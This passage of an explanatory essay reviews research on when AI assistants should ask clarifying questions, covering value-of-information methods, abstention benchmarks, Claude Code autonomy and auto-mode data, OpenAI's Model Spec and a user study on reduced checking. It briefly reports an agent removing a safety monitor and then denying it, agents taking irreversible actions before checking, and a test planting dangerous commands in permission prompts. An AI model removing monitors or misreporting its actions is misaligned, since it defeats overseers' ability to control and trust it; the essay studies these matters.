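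A language model has to supply most of the numbers. It lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability, predicts how each kind of user would answer the question, and then re-estimates the probabilities for each predicted answer. To keep this manageable, Dong and colleagues limited the agent to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

The rule for deciding whether to ask was tested with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, recommending a flight and shopping from vague instructions. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In a test that mixed the animals and diseases and deducted a small amount from the score for each question, the rule scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the strongest rival, which kept asking until its confidence passed 90%. A correct disease earned ten times as many points as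 a correct animal, but the rival used the same confidence threshold for both.

This rule assumes that the task ends when the agent acts. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds the possibility of repair. Its method, REVOIR, compares the expected outcome if the agent asks first with the expected outcome if it acts and the user then corrects it. The agent asks only if asking is still better after accounting for the effort involved. When users could easily correct a wrong answer to an ambiguous question, REVOIR often estimated no advantage to asking first, much as in the last row of the table.

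In a test of planning household tasks, REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions as a model specially trained to ask clarifying questions, yet satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with that model's 44%. REVOIR also did about 6% better than an agent that always asked. Models that reasoned for longer before deciding didn't get the same benefit, and generally asked less the more they reasoned.

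Nguyen-Hien and colleagues simulated the users in this test with language models, which they gave a hidden intent and told to answer accordingly. These simulated users always reply and never get annoyed. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it could undervalue a question whose answer is useful only when combined with the answer to another.

### When one action suits every possible preference

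An agent can sometimes decide whether to ask without using probabilities. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent helping a group choose an apartment without knowing how the group ranks two of the options. The agent should act if the same apartment comes out best under either ranking, and ask if each ranking leads to a different apartment. If no apartment meets the group's budget and commuting limits, asking about preferences can't help, so the agent should propose the smallest change to the limits that would make a choice possible.

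They built 4,320 tasks of this kind in matched pairs. The same piece of information was missing from both tasks in a pair, but it affected the right action in only one of them. In the pairs about limits, the difference was whether the request was feasible. A program worked out the correct decisions exactly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.57% of tasks. Of its 321 errors, 303 came in tasks where it already had enough information to act.

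Half of the tasks called for acting, so the model got about 14% of those wrong and less than 1% of the others. Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, also made most of its errors (468 of 551) in tasks where it should have acted. Both models were good at noticing when something was missing but worse at recognizing when it didn't matter.

On half of the tasks, Li, Lin and colleagues told the models exactly what an answer had to contain and asked for evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. These instructions raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy from 92.6% to 97.6% and Claude's from 85.7% to 94.2%. Before asking about a train, an assistant could likewise work out which ticket it would buy after each possible answer.

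The rule is useful when nobody knows how common each preference is, but it can make the agent ask too often when those frequencies are known. If 99 users in 100 want the 6:10 and one wants the 9:00, no single train suits everyone, so under the rule the agent should ask, even though the question is worth only 0.1 points with the values in the worked example. The tasks were also puzzles with a complete list of possible preferences, whereas a real user may want something the assistant never thought of.

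### Asking whatever reduces uncertainty most

Many agents choose questions by expected information gain, which is the uncertainty before the answer minus the average uncertainty after it. Researchers usually measure uncertainty as entropy. For the two trains, it is

−0.7 × log₂(0.7) − 0.3 × log₂(0.3) ≈ 0.88 bits

where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A reliable answer removes all 0.88 bits.

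Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that information gain doesn't account for what is at stake. Suppose users are evenly divided between aisle and window seats, and the right seat is worth 1 point. Asking about the seat yields one bit of information but is worth only 0.5 points. Asking about the train yields less information but is worth 3 points. An agent that followed information gain would ask about the seat first. The measure also assigns some value to the question that people answer correctly 70% of the time, because the answer removes about 0.1 bits of uncertainty, even though it can't improve the booking.

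Information gain can still be useful for training an agent. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to write questions for another agent that was handling requests from simulated shop and airline customers. The training rewarded each question by how much the exchange raised the probability that the model assigned to the customer's true goal. Not asking earned a reward of zero, while a question that only added confusion earned a negative one.

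Across five agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with them, and tasks took an average of only 0.3 extra steps. An untrained model several times larger asked more than twice as many questions, but success fell slightly, to 23.0%. When Deng and colleagues varied the number of questions allowed, success improved up to a point and then levelled off or fell. They think unnecessary exchanges distracted the agent from the task.

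One of their comparisons suggests a limit on what any question could achieve. A weak agent completed 15.4% of tasks when the customer's request was vague, 17.8% with the trained questioner, and 18% when it received the customer's full intentions at the start. Even when it knew what the customer wanted, it failed more than four times in five. A better agent would fail less often, but the value of a question always depends on whether the agent can use the answer.

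### Should the agent ask the user or look it up?

An airline customer who wants a later flight may know what "later" means to her but not her ticket number. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, use a case like this to distinguish what only the user knows from what the agent can look up. In the 19,022 steps they analysed from the same kind of customer-service tasks, 89.1% of the cases concerned the outside world, such as a booking or an airline's rules, and 10.9% concerned the user. The proportions would differ for other work, but in tasks like these an agent could easily bother users with questions they needn't answer.

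Their method, PROUR, has a language model produce several interpretations of what the customer wants and predict the agent's next action under each. If the interpretations lead to different actions, the agent asks the customer. If they agree but the next action is still uncertain, it checks the booking system or the rules. If neither kind of uncertainty is high, it acts. In symbols, the method splits the total uncertainty about the next action into two parts:

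total uncertainty = (disagreement between interpretations) + (average uncertainty within each interpretation)

PROUR completed 28.17% of tasks, compared with 23.60% for the best earlier method and 17.40% for the agent on its own. It also took fewer steps than either. A version that could only ask the customer reached 25.15%, and one that could only look things up reached 22.85%, so both abilities contributed. The agent was again a small model; with a stronger one, success rose from 37.12% to 48.20%.

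Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, draws a similar distinction using only a prompt. An agent that reports 50% confidence may be facing a hard task or a vague request, and only the vague request is a reason to ask. So before each action, the agent separately scores how incomplete the request is and how likely its action is to help. If the incompleteness score is at least 0.5 out of 1, the agent must ask.

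To test this, Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in a shopping test and a household test. An instruction to put a mug in a particular place, for example, became "put a mug somewhere". Across five models in the household test, agents with the two scores had an F1 73% higher than agents with a single confidence score. F1 is high only if an agent asks in most of the cases where it should and rarely asks when it shouldn't. However, average success over all the tests fell slightly, from 28.6% to 27.0%. The agents seem to have put some of their effort into considering whether the request was complete.

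### How much do errors in the inputs matter?

In all these tests, researchers set the score themselves, so they knew what a correct result was worth. But a user who asks an assistant for a train doesn't tell it that the wrong one would cost her £10.

A rough estimate is often enough. If there is a 30% chance of a mistake and a question costs 17p, the assistant should ask whenever the mistake would cost more than about 57p, so it doesn't need to know whether the true cost is £5 or £15. Rough estimates are riskier when a mistake is very unlikely and very costly. A 1% chance of deleting files worth £500 justifies a question costing up to £5, while a 0.01% chance justifies only 5p, and an assistant may have no good way to tell these chances apart.

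The stakes can also differ between users, which can make the majority's choice the wrong guess. Suppose the 70% of users who want the 6:10 would each lose £20 if they got the 9:00, because it costs more, while the 30% who want the 9:00 would each lose £100 if they got the 6:10, because they would have to pay for childcare or a taxi. Booking the 6:10 for everyone loses an average of 0.3 × £100 = £30 per user, while booking the 9:00 loses 0.7 × £20 = £14. If the assistant doesn't ask, it should book the 9:00, even though most users don't want it.

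Poorly calibrated confidence is probably a bigger problem. An assistant is well calibrated if it is right 90% of the time when it is 90% sure. Suppose it is 95% sure that each user wants the 6:10 but is right only 70% of the time. It will value the question at 0.5 points when it is worth 3, so if asking subtracts 1 point, it won't ask when it should. Matsnev found that GPT-5.1's confidence exceeded its success rate in all five tests, with average gaps of 24 to 66 percentage points. Those tests measured confidence about completing a task, which may differ from confidence about what someone prefers, but the relatives who predicted patients' choices about stroke treatment were also overconfident.

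An assistant could test its confidence by asking questions on a small random sample of tasks, even when it is confident, and counting how often the answer differs from what it expected. This would be a better check than comparing its confidence with how often users correct it, because users don't correct mistakes they never notice. Users would have to answer a few unnecessary questions, but their answers would show whether the assistant can identify the minority who want something unusual.

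### Preferences that don't exist until someone asks

The calculation assumes that the user already prefers one of the trains and that the question reveals which. *Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making* defines preferences as the choices people favour after considering their values. By that definition, someone who hasn't thought about the two trains may value saving money and sleeping late without yet preferring either train.

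A good question can then reveal a preference and also help her choose better, for example by leading her to notice that the 6:10 means getting up at five. An assistant can't estimate this second benefit from how likely she is to "want" each train before it asks.

A bad question can also create a preference. In Halpern's trial of advance directives, many patients' answers depended on which option was preselected on the form. An economist who treated those answers as correct would conclude that patients had stated what they wanted on every version of the form.

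Researchers can partly test whether the way a question is asked affects the answer by asking similar people the same question in different ways. If the answers barely change, it is reasonable to treat them as evidence of what people want. If they change a lot, the calculation needs another standard, such as whether people remain content with their choice after living with it, although people can be content with a poor choice.

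### The worth of being consulted

The calculations so far give a question no value if the assistant would have done the right thing anyway. Health economists tend to calculate value the same way. *Exploring the Cost Effectiveness of Shared Decision Making* (Kremer, Hiligsmann and colleagues, 2020) modelled drug treatment for multiple sclerosis in the Netherlands. It estimated that shared decision-making would cost €17,875 for each extra year of life in full health, and described this as potentially cost-effective.

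In their model, consulting patients could help by changing which drug they started, how long they continued with it or how reliably they took it. The sizes of these effects were largely assumed, including a halving of the rate at which patients stopped a drug. In the model, a patient who would have received the same drug and taken it just as faithfully gained nothing from being consulted. If Funer and Hempeler are right that a choice is an act as well as evidence of what the patient prefers, the model omits any value in making the choice oneself.

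The rule in *Proactive Service Agents* can account for part of what is missing, because an answer can change what the agent is authorised to do. An assistant may be 99.9% sure that a user wants to resign and still need her permission to send the email, even though her "yes" would tell it almost nothing new.

Being consulted may have value beyond improving the choice. This value could be added to the calculation as a separate amount, w, so that a perfectly answered question about the two trains would be worth 3 + w. As an assistant gets better at guessing, the 3 shrinks towards zero and w stays the same, so for a very accurate assistant w would largely determine whether to ask. The value of w is probably close to zero for a train ticket, or below zero for someone who finds the question a nuisance, and much larger for a resignation. Researchers could estimate it by offering people one assistant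 that always asks and another that never does, and measuring how many wrong guesses they would accept before they preferred to be asked.

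## How often do AI assistants ask, and what do their questions do to users?

A user who has just answered two questions may read the assistant's reply differently. The worked example with two trains left this out, because it assumed that a question's only effect is to improve the assistant's choice. How much this matters depends partly on how often assistants ask. The best figures come from coding agents, because the companies that make them can count every pause.

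### How often a coding agent stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 to early 2026. It divides the work into turns, which begin when Claude starts working and end when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from nearly 25 minutes in late September to more than 45 minutes by early January.

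In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted Claude more on complex tasks, but the increase was smaller. On those tasks, Claude stopped itself more often than users interrupted it.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. That may be right, but complex tasks also contain more to be uncertain about. Suppose, for illustration, that writing a compiler involves fifty times as many choices as editing a line of code. An agent that asks twice as often when writing the compiler is then asking about a much smaller share of its choices. Anthropic also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent presents a plan before starting, may affect the count.

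The study also sorted the common reasons for stopping.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
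| To get missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

When the agent offers a choice between approaches, the choice is probably sometimes technical rather than a question about what the user wants. Most users would happily let the agent decide how to arrange a database, but only the user knows whether she wants a quick fix or a thorough one. Even if every such choice depended on the user's preferences, these choices and the stops to clarify vague requests would together make up only 48% of stops. Much of the rest was about test results and passwords, so the number of stops overstates how often the agent asks people what they want.

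Some of the interruptions probably supplied information that Claude should have asked for. For example, a user might break in to explain that the company uses an older version of a program. But the agent may have had no reason to suspect that it was missing this fact, and a rule for when to ask can't help in that case. Claude itself classified the reasons for the interruptions, because Anthropic's privacy rules prevented its researchers from reading the sessions.

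### Approval habits, and a planted command

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise, but now do so by watching and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving every step.

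That is plausible for some of them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the study, notes that both interruption rates are low, and that even experienced users don't interrupt more than 90% of turns. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who distrust the agent probably stop using it long before their 750th session, so part of the change may come from who keeps using it.

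Anthropic found a similar pattern among agents that other companies build on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer. An agent that asked for confirmation only before irreversible actions would interrupt the user about once every 125 actions, if it recognised them all. Claude made these classifications too, and Anthropic's checks found that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

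The February figures on approval predate a change to the product. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode, a separate classifier, rather than the user, checks each action and blocks any that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking for manual approval if Claude can't make progress. Cursor, another coding tool, has a similar reviewer, and about 7% of the chats that use it are interrupted at least once. Those interruptions are about permission, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent asks what someone prefers.

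Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of its permission prompts. This is consistent with the idea that people consider a question when it gives them something to disagree with, and approve requests like "Shall I go ahead?" without much thought. But a plan is longer than a single command and more likely to contain something the user dislikes, so the higher rejection rate doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully.

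Anthropic also tested how carefully people approve permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with an obviously dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command, while the classifier blocked it in 937 cases (89%).

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, but it could also reflect differences between people, because testers who approve everything instantly get through more prompts in a session than those who read them.

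The experiment has other weaknesses as a guide to ordinary users. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a disaster would not have harmed them, and Anthropic was arguing for its own new default. The 89% also doesn't measure how often the classifier blocks safe commands. But the refusal rate was only 13.6%, so real users could be several times more careful and still miss about half of the dangerous commands.

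Anthropic's data from real work support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Nobody assigned these users to a mode, so the work done in each may have differed in risk.

### Do models stop at the right moments?

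In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote tasks in pairs that are the same except for one detail, which makes it right to act in one and wrong in the other. The pairs make it possible to tell which of an agent's pauses were necessary, which a record of the pauses alone can't show.

In one task, the user asks an agent to confirm that a file is the approved 2024 draft of a privacy policy and then write a briefing from it. The file's properties give the year as 2024, but the official register lists it as 2025. The agent should notice the conflict and either decline or ask. Such tasks come in pairs, and in the other task the evidence agrees, so the agent should write the briefing.

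The benchmark has 263 pairs, and an agent passes a pair only if it acts when it should and holds back when it should. The pairs cover eight reasons for holding back. Agents can detect five before they start: a missing detail, an ambiguous action, conflicting requirements, high stakes and a lack of suitable tools. The other three (a tool that fails, conflicting evidence and a new risk) appear only once the agent is working.

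An agent that always acts, or always refuses, fails every pair. One that acts with probability *p* regardless of the task passes a pair with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%. The best of the 17 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and 13 passed fewer than half.

Those scores are less bad than they sound, because an agent has to be right on both kinds of task to pass. If it were equally accurate on both, and its mistakes on one were unrelated to its mistakes on the other, a score of 59.5% would mean it was right about 77% of the time on each, which is still poor for an agent with access to someone's bank account.

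The most damaging failures came from agents that stopped too late. Asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure, some agents cancelled first, discovered that they couldn't make the new booking and then told the user. Asking at that point is useless because the user has already lost the original flight and can't get the new one. Likewise, the surgeon in *Mohr* had to ask about the second ear before he operated on it. Liu and colleagues also found that knowing when to hold back was largely unrelated to skill at completing tasks, so more capable models won't necessarily be better at it.

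AgentAbstain counts refusing and asking as equally correct, so it doesn't test whether an agent asks a good question. AI programs wrote the tasks, although three human reviewers each rated at least 94% of a sample of 100 pairs as well designed. The tests, finished by May 2026, included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but companies have since released several stronger models.

It is harder to say whether models ask too little or too much. ClarifyMT-Bench, a test of how models handle unclear requests in conversation, found that they ask too little. But in the apartment-hunting puzzles of *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, most of GPT-6 Astra's errors came when it should have acted. These results may conflict more because of differences between the tests than between the models. A puzzle about whether to ask prompts a model to look for missing information, while a chat about a holiday gives it no such hint.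 An assistant could therefore ask too much in one setting and too little in another, and a single average would hide both problems.

### What developers want their models to do

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, and issued a new version on October 29, 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions, so that they can use judgement where the instructions don't cover a situation.

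OpenAI wants the model to state its assumption or ask, instead of deciding silently, when a matter is unclear or sensitive or an action is costly. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec, gives one of the Spec's examples. An agent that pays a user's bills automatically should check with the user before paying a bill if its bank details have changed.

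In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new spec with the previous one and welcomes a longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover every reading where possible. It should check with the user if they might not endorse the request on reflection, or if a new opportunity has come up that they might want.

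OpenAI also limits how far a model may infer what people want. According to the Spec, a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. The model can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made. This is close to Funer and Hempeler's view of predictions about patients, and hard to reconcile with Earp and colleagues' advice about the patient who feared needles.

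The new version also has a section on memory, and its rules would prevent some of the problems with standing instructions. A model shouldn't store a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. It should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred. An inferred preference should never override an explicit instruction from the same person or from anyone with more authority over the model.

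OpenAI expanded its guidance on controlling and communicating side effects, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). But it also moved the principle from the root level, which users can't override, to the user level, which they can. Mowshowitz regrets the move, though he relays Claude Opus's opinion that it changes little in practice, given what users could already do. At the root level, OpenAI added that a model should treat its side effects as real even if the task looks like a test, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise.

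Mowshowitz considers the two versions similar overall. He mainly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The bill-paying example seems to support this. Changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud, and hardly anyone would want an agent to pay without checking. A bill from the usual company for twice the usual amount would be more instructive, since the increase might be an error or the result of a cold winter.

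Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's constitution for Claude puts more emphasis on character and virtue, while OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same. For irreversible steps in Claude Code, Anthropic also relies on the auto mode classifier, which doesn't depend on Claude's judgement of when to stop. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

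These documents are better evidence of what companies want than of what their models do. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. A week before publishing it, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### What happens after people answer

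Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested how asking sensible questions first changes the way people treat an assistant's reply. They recruited 180 people online and gave each three everyday decisions from a set of six, such as buying earbuds, renting an apartment in Chicago or arranging dinner with friends. Half the participants got the assistant's recommendation straight away, while the other half answered two questions first.

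Every decision had three parts, each with a firm requirement and an open preference. For a smart lock, one requirement was installation within a week, and the open preference was whether to install the lock oneself or have someone else do it. The assistant asked about the preferences in two of the three parts. Each question offered two options with an advantage and a drawback of each, so these were good questions by the standards of the medical research on wording.

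The recommendation was about 200 words long and had one paragraph for each part. If a participant had answered a question about a part, the paragraph followed her answer. Otherwise, the researchers' program picked one of the two options at random.

Each participant saw three recommendations. One met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one of them. For example, someone who had chosen to install the lock herself might read a recommendation to do so, but with a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. The list of requirements stayed on the screen beside the recommendation, so she could catch the mistake without looking anything up.

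| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a sound recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Named the flaw when requesting changes | 38% | 30% |
| Said afterwards that they had noticed the flaw | 50% | 40% |
| Requested a change to suit their own preferences | 19% | 11% |
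| Satisfaction with the assistant, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |

People who answered questions also felt that the assistant better understood what mattered to them (5.4 out of 7, against 4.9). Their ratings of its general trustworthiness were not significantly different. They seem to have felt that the assistant was handling this particular task well, without coming to think of it as more reliable in general.

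Part of the change was a real benefit. Participants who answered no questions had their preferences filled in at random, so a recommendation could meet every requirement and still give a lively hotel to someone who wanted a quiet one. It makes sense that they asked for more changes. People who answered questions had less to correct, which partly explains their shorter review time.

The rise from 39% to 52% is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, because participants could reject a flawed recommendation without seeing the flaw, for example because they wanted a different sort of hotel. The more direct measures are whether participants named the flaw and whether they later said they had noticed it. Both rates were lower among those who had answered questions, but either difference could be due to chance.

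A comparison within the group that answered questions is more convincing. Participants accepted the recommendation unchanged 60% of the time when the flaw was in the part the assistant had asked about, and 43% of the time when it was in the part the assistant hadn't asked about. The 43% was not much more than among people who had answered no questions. Participants also named the flaw less often in the parts they had discussed (23% against 37%), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. So nearly all of the extra acceptance of flawed recommendations came from the parts where the assistant had asked a question and followed the answer.

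This result is a problem for anyone designing an assistant. Once the user has said that she will install the lock herself and sees that the assistant has listened, she seems to treat everything about the installation as settled, including the deadline, which the assistant never asked her about.

### Why would a question make people check less?

Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. One comes from research on conversation, where people ask, answer and acknowledge in order to establish that they have understood each other well enough to continue. Linguists and psychologists call this grounding. Answering a question and seeing the answer reflected in the reply may give a user the sense that a topic is closed. (Language models do far less grounding than people do and tend to carry on as if everyone already agreed, according to research by Shaikh and others that the paper cites.)

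The other explanation is that the reply suited people better. People skim a paragraph that matches what they have just asked for because it looks well considered. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because everyone who answered a question also got a paragraph based on their answer. A future experiment could do so by giving some people a recommendation based on preferences they had stated weeks earlier, without asking them anything on the day. If they checked it just as little, the cause would be the fit rather than the conversation.

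If the conversation makes people careless, an assistant could avoid the problem by guessing well from stored preferences. But if the carelessness comes from the fit, a very accurate guess would make people just as careless as a question does, and so would anything else that makes an assistant better at its job.

People who had answered questions may also have read faster because they already knew the topic. Zheng and colleagues point out that familiarity alone wouldn't explain why these readers accepted more flaws in the parts they had discussed.

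Across both groups, even participants who said afterwards that they had spotted the problem left the faulty paragraph unchanged 24% of the time. Those who had only suspected that something was wrong left it unchanged 90% of the time, about the same as those who had noticed nothing. An assistant that only makes its user suspect a problem therefore gives them little protection.

### Is the trade worth making?

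Two-thirds of the recommendations in this experiment contained a planted flaw, presumably far more than a good assistant would produce. Suppose instead that only 10 recommendations in 100 are flawed, and that people behave as they did in the experiment. Asking first would lead them to accept about 13.5 more of the 90 sound recommendations (15% of 90) and 1.3 more of the 10 flawed ones (13% of 10). Asking first would then be worthwhile unless the harm from accepting a flawed recommendation were more than about ten times the benefit of accepting a sound one.

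That trade-off is easy to accept for earbuds, but for a pension or a drug, one bad recommendation could easily outweigh ten convenient ones. The calculation also slightly overstates the benefit of the questions, because people who rarely meet a flaw probably check even less than these participants did. The behavior of the testers who had already clicked through 50 permission prompts suggests this could happen.

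The experiment's design limits how far its numbers apply. The recommendations were paragraphs that language models had written in advance, and participants sent a prewritten request instead of typing their own. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody had to live in the apartment or wait for the lock. People spending their own money might check a recommendation more carefully, but people hurrying to finish a real task might check less than paid participants who were told to compare the recommendation with the requirements. Everyone got two questions in the same format, so the results don't show whether the harm grows with the number of questions.

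The main experiment also tested only one kind of flaw, recommendations that broke a requirement. In a pilot study with 21 people, six spotted a flaw of this kind, but only one spotted a factual error, which could be found only by checking a source. The researchers dropped factual errors from the main experiment because so few people caught them. An assistant's real mistakes will often be factual errors, and people may already check for these so rarely that a question from the assistant could not reduce their checking much.

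Most earlier research that Zheng and colleagues describe looked at whether questions improve the assistant's answer or the user's experience of it. Some studies report better results on the task, including a 2025 experiment by Chen, Tong and others with Dango, a program that helps people reorganise data. In web search, good questions helped people explore a subject and find what they wanted, while poor ones hindered them. Another study found that questions increased users' trust and confidence but could also demand more mental effort.

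Questions can also make people more critical if they accompany an answer and concern its reasoning. Danry and others found in 2023 that people got better at telling sound claims from flawed ones when an AI system framed its explanations as questions. "Does a lock that arrives in two weeks meet your deadline?" prompts the user to check a recommendation, while "Would you rather install it yourself?" asks for a preference. An assistant could ask both, but that would mean another interruption.

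The research on health conversations that Zheng and colleagues cite reports that people preferred the replies and found them more helpful. Those ratings don't measure whether people also checked the advice less. Suppose a woman tells a health assistant that she is allergic to penicillin, and it asks whether she would rather take tablets twice a day or four times. She says twice, and it recommends a twice-daily tablet that contains penicillin. If the smart lock result carries over, she would be more likely to miss the mistake than if the assistant hadn't asked about tablets, and she would probably rate the conversation as more helpful.
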